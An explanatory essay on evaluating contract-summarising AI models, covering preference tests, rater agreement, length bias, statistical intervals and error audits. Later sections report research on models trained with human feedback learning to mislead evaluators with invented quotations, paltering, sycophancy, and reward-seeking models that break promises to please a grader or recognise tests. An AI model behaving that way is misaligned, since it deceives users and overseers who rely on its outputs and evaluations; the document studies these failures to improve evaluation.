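Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down a "naive interpretation" of each summary before they saw the original post. Someone who has already read the source tends to fill gaps in a summary without noticing, so this step brought out ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed. It suits the contract example especially well, because the manager may never open the contract. The vendor's raters could work through each pair as follows:

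1. Read each summary without the contract, and write down what it implies for the decision, such as "renews on 1 April, so cancel by 1 January".
2. Open the contract and check both interpretations against it.
3. Choose the better summary and record how strong the preference is. The 2020 study used a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other.
4. Write a sentence or two explaining the choice.

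The written reasons help the vendor interpret the win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped their experts' reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. A vendor could fix the formatting in an afternoon, but getting a model to follow instructions is harder.

Human comparisons are slow. Each comparison in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average, although the tasks took a professional seven hours to complete. If comparing two summaries of a contract also took an hour, a test with 400 contracts and three raters per contract would take 1,200 hours of rating in total.

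Raters will sometimes see no real difference between two summaries, and the vendor has to decide in advance how to count these ties. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the new model wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. Its win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win, 62.5% if the vendor drops the ties, and 70% if it counts them as wins. Liu and colleagues split ties evenly, which is the safest default because the two models' win rates then add up to 100%. *GDPval* included ties in its headline figure, reporting that experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's documents to be as good as the human expert's or better. That is a reasonable figure to publish, but it isn't a win rate, and 50% would not mean that the model and the human experts were evenly matched.

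### Agreement between raters

Raters often disagree, even after training. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same summary, excluding comparisons in which either was indifferent. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Who agreed with whom | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Summaries from a small supervised model | 77% |
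| Researchers with each other | The same | 73% |
| Raters with researchers | Main evaluation against reference summaries | 73% |
| Raters with each other | The same | 73% |
| One rater with researchers | Training comparisons that several raters judged | 72% |
| Majority of three raters with researchers | The same | 77% |

The raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so most of the disagreement probably came from the task rather than from poor work. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased this agreement. If each rater matched the researchers 72% of the time and their mismatches were independent, the majority would match 81% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, which suggests that some pairs of summaries divide any group of raters, or that the researchers' own choices were partly arbitrary.

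Gooding and Mansoor found pairs of this kind in the 2020 data. Of 22 judgements on two summaries of a post about a road trip, 11 favoured each summary. On another pair, about a woman dating a married man, all 22 favoured the same summary. They argue that agreement depends heavily on how far apart the two summaries are in quality. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that raters are bad at their job. If the vendor's new model is only a light revision of the current one, the two summaries in many pairs will be nearly identical, and agreement may not be far above 50%.

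Agreement figures from different studies are also hard to compare. *GDPval* reports 71% agreement between experts, but its formula gives half credit when one rater chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. Raters picking at random among win, tie and loss would score 56% on that measure.

When the researchers in the 2020 study discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion is useful when training raters, but during the test it would let one persuasive rater decide several people's choices.

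Raters' standards can drift over weeks of work. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches, and checked whether raters' preference between the two changed. It stayed roughly constant. Liu and colleagues tested raters' consistency by showing them 5% of samples twice. They also calculated agreement after every 20 samples, sent reminders of the guidelines when it fell too low, and excluded raters whose scores diverged too far from everyone else's.

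**Influential raters.** With a small panel, one person's taste could decide the result. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) checked for this. Four raters compared an AI system with human audiologists on simulated cases, and agreement between individual raters was only moderate. The researchers calculated the result for each rater separately, then recalculated the overall result leaving out each rater in turn. The AI system came out ahead every time. The contract vendor should run the same check and report any rater whose removal changes the conclusion.

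### One overall choice or separate ratings

An overall choice lets raters weigh everything that matters to them, but it doesn't show how they weighed it. In one example from the 2020 paper, a woman who grew up without her mother wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary said that she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said, and that she doubted her bridal party could get things done. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three the second. A 4–3 result can therefore conceal a disagreement about whether accuracy or coverage matters more. The researchers picked this pair because it was difficult, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

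Separate ratings make such conflicts visible. In the 2020 study, raters scored accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. A 4 for coverage meant that the summary lacked at least one important piece of information needed to understand the situation. A 4 for coherence meant that mistakes or confusing phrasing made the summary a bit hard to understand.

Liu and colleagues used a similar method with a five-point scale. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness. They scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower for coherence than the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers argue that an overall judgement mixes fluency with content and so can overrate a model that writes smoothly. The argument is plausible, but their data support it only partly, because the same raters also ranked the human summaries higher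 overall by a wide margin.

Ratings have weaknesses too. One rater's 5 may be another's 6, and someone who has just chosen a favourite may give it high marks for everything. The vendor can reduce the second problem by having different raters from those who chose the favourite score the qualities, one summary at a time with the contract open.

Collecting both an overall choice and ratings makes sense, because the choice shows whether managers would welcome the new model and the ratings show why. If the new model wins 62% of comparisons but scores lower for accuracy than the current one, the vendor should investigate before switching.

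### Controlling for length

Raters' preference for longer summaries can inflate a win rate. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a choice. For the contract vendor's two models, the formula would be

$$P(\text{new preferred}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \gamma \log\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{current}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of each summary, $\sigma$ again converts a number into a probability, $\gamma$ is the effect of length on raters' choices, and $\alpha$ is the new model's advantage apart from length. The vendor estimates $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ from all the comparisons. When the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero, so $\sigma(\alpha)$ is the predicted win rate at equal length.

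Suppose the new model wins 62% of comparisons, its summaries are typically 30% longer, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. A win rate of 62% corresponds to log odds of 0.49, of which length accounts for $0.8 \times \log 1.3 = 0.21$. The remaining 0.28 corresponds to a win rate of 57%. In the 2020 study, correcting for length also lowered the larger model's win rate by about 5 points. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

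The regression can separate the effect of length from that of other qualities only if the new model's summary is sometimes the shorter one. Stiennon and colleagues restricted the length of their reference summaries partly for this reason. If the new model's summaries are always twice as long, no formula can show how the model would do at equal length. The vendor would have to give both models the same word limit and run the test again.

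A win rate corrected for length may be less accurate than the uncorrected one. A contract summary may be longer because it includes the renewal clause, which is a good reason for a manager to prefer it, or because it repeats itself. The vendor should report the win rate with and without the correction, along with the average lengths, and use the raters' written reasons to judge whether the extra length was useful content or repetition.

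### The win rate and its uncertainty

Suppose three raters judge each of the 400 pairs, there are no ties, and the majority prefers the new model's summary for 248 contracts. The win rate is 248/400, or 62%. A different sample of 400 contracts would have given a slightly different figure, so the vendor should report an interval as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for results that are either a win or a loss:

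$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.62 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400}} = 0.62 \pm 0.048$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from 57% to 67%. If the vendor repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate.

In this formula $n$ is the number of contracts, not the number of judgements. The three judgements on each contract compare the same two summaries, so they provide less information than judgements on three different contracts would. Using all 1,200 judgements from the three raters as $n$ would make the interval too narrow, at 59% to 65%.

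A majority vote also changes what the figure means. If, for every contract, 62% of managers would prefer the new summary, a majority of three raters would choose it for about 68% of contracts. The vendor should therefore say "most raters preferred the new summary for 62% of contracts", not "62% of managers prefer the new model".

**Small samples.** Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the standard formula on simulated data and found that its intervals are too narrow when samples are small. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

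$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For 248 wins out of 400, the standard formula and the Wilson interval both give 57% to 67%. The choice of formula matters more for a small stratum. If the new model won 18 of 20 comparisons on amended contracts, the standard formula would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible, while the Wilson interval would be 70% to 97%.

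### Contracts from the same customer

Both formulas assume that the 400 results are independent, but ten contracts from one company may share a template and a lawyer. If the new model handles that template well, it may win all ten comparisons for the same reason. Statisticians call such a group of contracts a cluster.

Miller gives a formula that takes account of clusters. When every customer supplies the same number of contracts, it simplifies to

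$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (w_c - m\hat{p})^2}$$

Here $w_c$ is the number of wins among the $m$ contracts from customer $c$, and $m\hat{p}$ is the number expected at the overall win rate, 6.2 out of ten. The formula squares the difference between the two for each customer and sums the squares. If the new model tends to win or lose a customer's contracts together, the differences are larger and the standard error grows. In one reading test that Miller analysed, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In another it was only 10% larger.

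Before the test, the vendor has no results to put into this formula, but it can estimate the effect from the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between customers. With $m$ contracts from each customer, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

With an average win rate of 62%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that customers' true win rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The correlation widens the interval by a factor of 1.38, the square root of 1.9, so it runs from 55% to 69%. The 400 contracts provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

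Whether the vendor needs this wider interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that evaluators often report one figure without specifying which they mean. The paper is about benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies to customers in a preference test. The vendor tested contracts from all 40 of its customers, so for a claim about those 40, differences between customers add no sampling error and 57% to 67% is about right. For a claim about companies that have not yet signed up, the 40 are only a sample, and the vendor should report 55% to 69%.

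Equal numbers from each customer also give each customer equal weight. Suppose one company submits a fifth of all contracts, the other 39 submit equal shares of the rest, and the new model won only four of the large company's ten comparisons. It won 244 of the other 390, or 62.6%. Weighted by volume, the win rate is

$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 62.6\% = 58\%$$

This figure describes the vendor's monthly workload better than 62% does, but a fifth of the figure now depends on ten contracts. If volume matters to the decision, the vendor should test more contracts from its largest customers.

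Software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates intervals for paired and clustered results. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the variation between and within groups together. These models often give narrower intervals but depend on more assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave intervals of the right width.

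### How many comparisons the test needs

The vendor should settle the size of the test before it starts, since stopping as soon as the new model pulls ahead would favour the new model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a test is to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the vendor would switch models for a true win rate of 55%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting it against 50%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The number of independent comparisons it needs is approximately

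$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a result equally likely to be a win or a loss. Because the difference is squared, halving it to 2.5 points would require four times as many comparisons. With 400 independent comparisons, the vendor could reliably detect a win rate of 57% or more. The design effect of 1.9 would raise that minimum to about 60%.

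For its existing customers, the vendor can reach 780 contracts by testing 20 from each. For a claim about new customers, more contracts from the same companies soon add little information. At a correlation of 0.1, contracts from 40 customers can't provide more information than 400 independent ones, however many are tested, because the limit is the number of customers divided by $\rho$. Matching 780 independent contracts at ten per customer would take nearly 1,500 contracts from about 150 customers. The vendor doesn't have that many customers, so it can't reliably distinguish a 55% win rate among future customers from no preference.

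The test is also too small to rank the customers. If the new model won three of ten comparisons at one customer, the Wilson interval for its win rate there would run from 11% to 60%. Even if the true win rate were 62% everywhere, one or two of the 40 customers would probably show three wins or fewer by chance. The vendor should test more contracts from a customer with a result this low before concluding that the new model works poorly there.

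## Why readers can prefer a summary that is wrong

A larger preference test gives a more precise win rate, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make. If raters tend to overlook exceptions in contracts, a test on 4,000 contracts will have the same bias as a test on 400. The problem is worse for a summariser trained on human feedback, because training has already adjusted its writing to what people notice and overlook.

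Suppose a contract renews for a year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice, but requires only 30 days if the supplier has raised its prices. One summary gives both notice periods in a long, awkward sentence, while another gives only the 90-day period in a simple one. A rater who misses the exception will probably choose the simpler summary, and training on that choice makes the model more likely to write similar sentences. A manager who reads such a sentence 60 days before renewal, after a price rise, will wrongly conclude that it is too late to cancel.

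When the vendor later runs a preference test, new raters who miss the same kind of exception as the training raters will also prefer summaries that leave it out. Testing on contracts kept out of training doesn't prevent this, and using new raters prevents it only if they read contracts more carefully than the people who supplied the training comparisons.

### What a preference test can and can't detect

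Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of a model's output. $R^*$ is its correctness, as experts without a time limit would judge it. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that people give in practice, usually in a hurry. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score used in training, which normally comes from a reward model. If all three are on the same scale, the amount by which training overrates a summary is

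$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = (R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}) + (R^{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

$R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}$ is the reward model's error in predicting people's ratings. A preference test can expose this error because people judge the summaries directly. $R^{\text{human}} - R^*$ is the error in the ratings themselves, and a preference test has the same error.

Suppose that before training on human feedback, 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a material error that raters would notice and 30 contain one they would miss. After training, the figures are 10 and 70. Raters see 80% fewer errors and the new model comfortably wins the preference test, but the true error rate is 8% both before and after training.

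### Over-optimisation and length

In the 2020 OpenAI study, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Raters then compared the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with raters' choices. For one of these summarisers, the logarithm of the probability ratio between it and the starting model averaged 250, compared with 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter model.

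This is called over-optimisation. The reward model had learned from a limited number of comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, and its scores became unreliable when training pushed the summariser towards unusual ones. The researchers saw the same pattern with ROUGE, an older measure based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but about 50%, no better than chance, on those from the model trained on human feedback.

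Over-optimisation is a good reason to run a preference test, since human raters revealed the problem. The study's results on length are less reassuring, because people partly shared the reward model's bias. The researchers had raters make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version.

| | All improving edits | Improving edits that shortened the summary |
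|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Larger reward model | 82.8% | 62.6% |

People were about 8 points less likely to recognise an improvement when it made the summary shorter, and the reward model was 20 points less likely. The reward model had apparently exaggerated a tendency that people already had, and training then rewarded the summariser for writing at length. The preference test can correct for this bias by controlling for length, which is easy to measure, but a habit of overlooking exceptions is much harder to include in a regression.

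Reward models can detect some serious errors. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It might also penalise a contract summary that confused the supplier with the customer. A wrong notice period may be harder to detect, because it reads just as well as the right one, while swapping roles often produces a summary that makes little sense.

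### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to recognise. In their main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had already established the correct answer.

The researchers trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after rejecting ten candidates who did badly in a trial, some of whom had agreed blindly with the model. The evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes for each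 question. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The training reward depended only on whether the program passed two easy tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

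| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although correctness barely changed. With the reward model for the question task, they were then wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the change. Evaluators had not become lazy either, since they used the full three minutes for questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained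 model's programs.

The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented or selective quotations. Before training, it sometimes invented nonsensical evidence or contradicted itself, which made its errors easier to spot. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

These results don't transfer directly to summaries, because Wen and colleagues studied only two tasks, evaluators of similar ability, and yes-or-no judgements. The time limit was also so short that the evaluators could only skim, since most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. A purchasing manager with ten minutes for a 60-page contract would also have to skim, but the vendor can give its raters more time.

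### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems in the question task. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received only a short extract, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the extract did not contain enough information to answer the question. That model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

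They repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they put the two flaws back but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text, and may not hold for other models or prompts.

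Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because people in a hurry can't check a long article either. However, they did not mention in their paper that the reward model lacked the passage, and they presented the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues have the better case on that point. But they did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands, though it is unclear how often ordinary training produces such models.

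For the contract vendor, the answer depends partly on who gives the feedback. Trained raters who read the whole contract can reward a summary for being correct. Managers who click a thumbs-up without opening the contract can only judge how the summary sounds, much like the reward model that never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. A well-known example is OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which made the model too agreeable. The vendor should also check that its summariser and reward model both receive the full contract, since a cut at page ten could hide the termination clause from both.

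Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond one flawed experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, Marketplace, the training also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. For example, it would be paltering to write in a contract summary that the customer may cancel at any time but leave out that they must still pay for the remaining four years.

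People may also prefer a summary that agrees with what they already believe. A manager might write, "Summarise the termination terms. I understand we can leave whenever we like." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the prompt signals, and measures it as a model's average rate of agreement across prompts that imply something false. A preference test that uses only the contracts won't detect this behaviour, and one that also includes managers' messages may reward it if the raters share the manager's belief and don't check it against the contract.

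### Why studies of summaries disagree

The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues is more directly relevant because it concerns summaries and recent models. The human summaries scored highest on content, while those by two of the models scored highest on coherence. The comparison used 1,820 source documents, each with one human summary and five by models. Three raters saw each document with all six summaries in random order, scored every summary on four qualities and then ranked them overall.

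The question put to raters can change the winner. On a subset of 120 documents, the researchers calculated how often the human summary beat the models on each quality:

| Quality | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% |
| Faithfulness | 68% |
| Conciseness | 49% |
| Coherence | 42% |

A test of how smoothly the summaries read would therefore have favoured the models, even though raters considered their summaries less faithful. Better prompting reduced the human lead in faithfulness but did not remove it. The human win rate fell to 65% when the models listed the main claims before writing, and to 64% when they checked and revised their own drafts.

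Of the texts in the study, the European Union laws are the most like contracts. In a sample of 24, one for each official language, the human summaries scored 0.45 points higher than the models' average for informativeness and 0.38 higher for faithfulness, on a five-point scale. The leads grew to 0.51 and 0.44 when people wrote new summaries that no model could have seen in training. Automatic checkers that compared individual claims with the source gave the human summaries of EU laws 0.85 and the models' summaries between 0.78 and 0.80.

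On popular-science summaries, by contrast, the human writers scored lower than the models when the checkers could consult only the source. Science writers often add background that is true but not in the research paper. For contracts, checking against the source alone is the right standard, because a reader will assume that every term in the summary is in the contract.

Human writers did better against the models on longer documents. When language models judged the popular-science summaries, the human-written ones scored higher for informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest. The model-written summaries' small advantage in coherence also disappeared on longer papers. This is a concern for supplier contracts, many of which are long.

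The researchers also asked the five models to write an abstract of the study itself, and found eight errors, at least one in each abstract. Claude named the wrong measure of agreement between raters and gave the number of language metrics as eight instead of seven. GPT named the wrong model as having the smallest gap to human summaries. One paper is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a reader without the source would have no reason to suspect errors like these.

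Earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions about models. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Pu, Gao and Wan in which people preferred language models' summaries to human ones. In a 2024 study by Zhang and others, models summarised news about as well as professional freelancers. In 2023, Adams and others had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite summaries to include more detail, and reported that the results were comparable to human summaries.

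For fluent writing to hide missing content in overall judgements, as Liu and colleagues argue it does, raters would have to give coherence much more weight than content. Suppose a rater's overall score is a weighted average of content (informativeness and faithfulness together) and coherence. On the EU laws, human summaries scored about 0.42 points higher than the models' on content and 0.05 lower on coherence, so coherence would need 89% of the weight for the overall scores to be equal. On the scientific talks, it would need 73%. Raters with the source in front of them are unlikely to care that much about style, and in fact they ranked the human summaries higher overall.

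So the question alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. News articles are shorter than novels and laws, and the quality of the human summaries varied between studies. Liu and colleagues also selected raters who agreed with experts and had them score faithfulness in the same task as the overall ranking, which may have made them think harder about content. But the question matters a great deal for readers who never open the source, because they can't judge faithfulness and may choose based on coherence and an impression of detail.

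The study is a reason to ask about content separately, but it doesn't predict how poorly any particular summariser will perform. The researchers describe their results as a snapshot, and developers have released newer models since. A vendor's summariser tuned for contracts might also do better than a general model given a single prompt.

### Models that aim at the grader

A summariser can exploit raters' blind spots without any representation of the raters, because training makes whatever they reward more likely. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions,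 so ordinary test scores can't distinguish them.

To separate the two, the researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on opposite accounts. In the first copy's documents, the grader valued completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Behaviour that followed the grader's supposed preference rather than the leadership's was evidence of reward-seeking.

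The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

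The evidence comes mainly from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that had no safety training, so it does not show that a finished summariser behaves this way. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. They also found that models sometimes recognised a test and chose the answer they predicted the evaluator would prefer. A sensible precaution for the contract vendor is to send test contracts through the same system as customers' contracts, with the same instructions and no mention of raters or scores. This removes obvious clues, but it doesn't help with errors that raters can't see, because a summariser that seeks high ratings has no incentive to avoid them.

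### Improving what raters can see

A well-run preference test shows which of two summarisers a particular group of readers prefers, for the documents and conditions tested. This helps in deciding whether to upgrade, because managers may stop using summaries they find confusing. The test can also reveal over-optimisation, repetition and poor organisation. It doesn't show how many summaries are wrong, and a high win rate is weak evidence of accuracy if the raters never checked the summaries against the contracts.

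Raters who have the contract can catch fabrications by looking up a stated discount or deadline. Omissions take longer to catch, because a rater has to read the whole contract to know what is missing. Access to the contract therefore helps little if raters don't have time to read it, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which had a three-minute limit, suggests. For a long contract, the vendor should set no time limit, or at least record how long raters spend and whether they open the relevant pages.

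Expert raters can help because they know what to check. A contract lawyer knows that an exception to the renewal clause may be in a schedule at the back, and that "reasonable endeavours" is a weaker promise than an unqualified duty. Experts can still be persuaded by a confident summary, especially outside their own field, and they may care about points that make no difference to a purchasing manager. The vendor could have managers choose the summary they prefer and have lawyers, working separately, check the terms. If the two groups favour different models, the managers may prefer theirs because of errors they can't see.

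The vendor can also measure how often its raters miss errors. It takes 50 summaries that lawyers have confirmed as correct, makes a second version of each with one wrong term, such as a notice period of 30 days instead of 90, and mixes these pairs into the preference test. If raters choose the wrong version in 15 of the 50 pairs, their estimated error rate is 30%, with a Wilson interval of 19% to 44%. A 62% win rate from the same raters would then be weak evidence of which model gets such terms right.

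Invented errors may be easier to spot than the ones a trained summariser makes. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad outputs. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. The vendor should therefore base at least some of the 50 pairs on real errors its summariser made during development, including errors that earlier raters overlooked.

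## Measuring how often summaries contain errors

Since raters can prefer a summary that is wrong, the vendor needs a separate count of errors. It draws 500 summaries at random from its monthly output and has people with legal training check each one against the contract it summarises. They look only for statements that the contract doesn't support and facts that the manager needed but the summary left out.

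### Marking one summary

1. The rater reads the contract without the summary and lists what a purchasing manager needs from it. A standard checklist covers the term, renewal, price changes, payment, minimum purchases and governing law, and the rater adds anything unusual.
2. The rater splits the summary into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own.
3. For each claim, the rater finds the relevant clause and marks the claim as supported, distorted or fabricated.
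4. The rater compares the list from step 1 with the summary and marks what is missing.
5. The rater grades each error as minor, material or severe under the vendor's written rules.
6. A second rater does all of this independently. The two then compare their marks, and the person whom the vendor named in advance settles any disagreement that remains.

The list comes first because a fluent summary can influence a rater's idea of what matters. A rater who reads the summary before the contract may not notice that the summary doesn't mention renewal.

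Here is a short invented summary of a supplier contract:

> Northfield Packaging will supply cardboard boxes for three years from 1 March 2026. Prices may rise by up to 3% a year. The customer pays within 30 days. Northfield, a family firm, delivers within ten working days.

The four sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | Contract | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield supplies cardboard boxes | Clause 1, the same | Supported |
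| The term is three years from 1 March 2026 | Clause 2, the same | Supported |
| Prices may rise by up to 3% a year | Clause 5 allows 3% or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher | Distortion, material |
| The customer pays within 30 days | Clause 6, the same | Supported |
| Northfield is a family firm | No mention | Fabrication, minor |
| Delivery takes up to ten working days | Clause 8, the same | Supported |

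The summary covers three of the six items on the checklist: the term, price changes and payment. The other three need a separate mark.

| What the manager needs | Contract | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Clause 12 renews the contract for a year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice | Omission, material |
| Minimum purchases | None | Nothing to report |
| Governing law | Clause 20, English law | Omission, minor |

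The price error is material because a manager might renew believing that prices can't rise by more than 3%. The rater marks it once, as a distortion, and doesn't also count the true price rule as missing. The summary has two material errors but counts as one faulty summary in the vendor's error rate.

Splitting a summary into claims can make one error count several times. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, discuss a summary that names Amazon where the source names Philips. When a rater splits that summary into facts, the one wrong name makes at least three of them false. The researchers prefer to describe each error in a sentence, and the vendor's raters could do the same: "The summary limits price rises to 3%, but clause 5 allows more when inflation is higher." This also makes it easier to grade the error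 and to see whether two raters found the same one.

Other kinds of source document need different error categories. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for marking summaries of conversations, includes categories for attributing a statement to the wrong speaker, putting turns in the wrong order and missing a turn. A summary of a sales meeting might report a promised discount correctly but attribute the promise to the buyer.

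Two raters are necessary because people differ so much in what they mark. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts, but often in different passages. Their overlap was 0.34 by the more lenient of two methods, where 1 means identical marking.

### Rates per claim and per summary

An error rate per claim is usually much lower than the rate per summary, because a summary gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If a share $q$ of claims is wrong, each summary has $k$ claims and errors occur independently, the share of summaries with at least one error is

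$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 11% of summaries with 12 claims would contain an error, as would 33% of summaries with 40 claims. In practice, errors tend to occur together. A model that overlooks a contract amendment may get the price, the term and the notice period wrong in one summary, so the share of summaries with errors would be lower than these figures.

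A summariser can also lower its error rate per claim by adding true but unnecessary statements, without correcting any errors. The vendor's pass mark applies to whole summaries rather than to individual claims because a manager acts on the whole text.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write medical notes from consultation transcripts and recruited 50 doctors to mark 450 notes. Two clinicians checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and marked every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

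The transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the unsupported sentences occurred independently of one another, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. This is close to the 31.3% of notes with a verified failure in the 2026 audit of AI scribes, but the two studies counted different things, so the match may be a coincidence.

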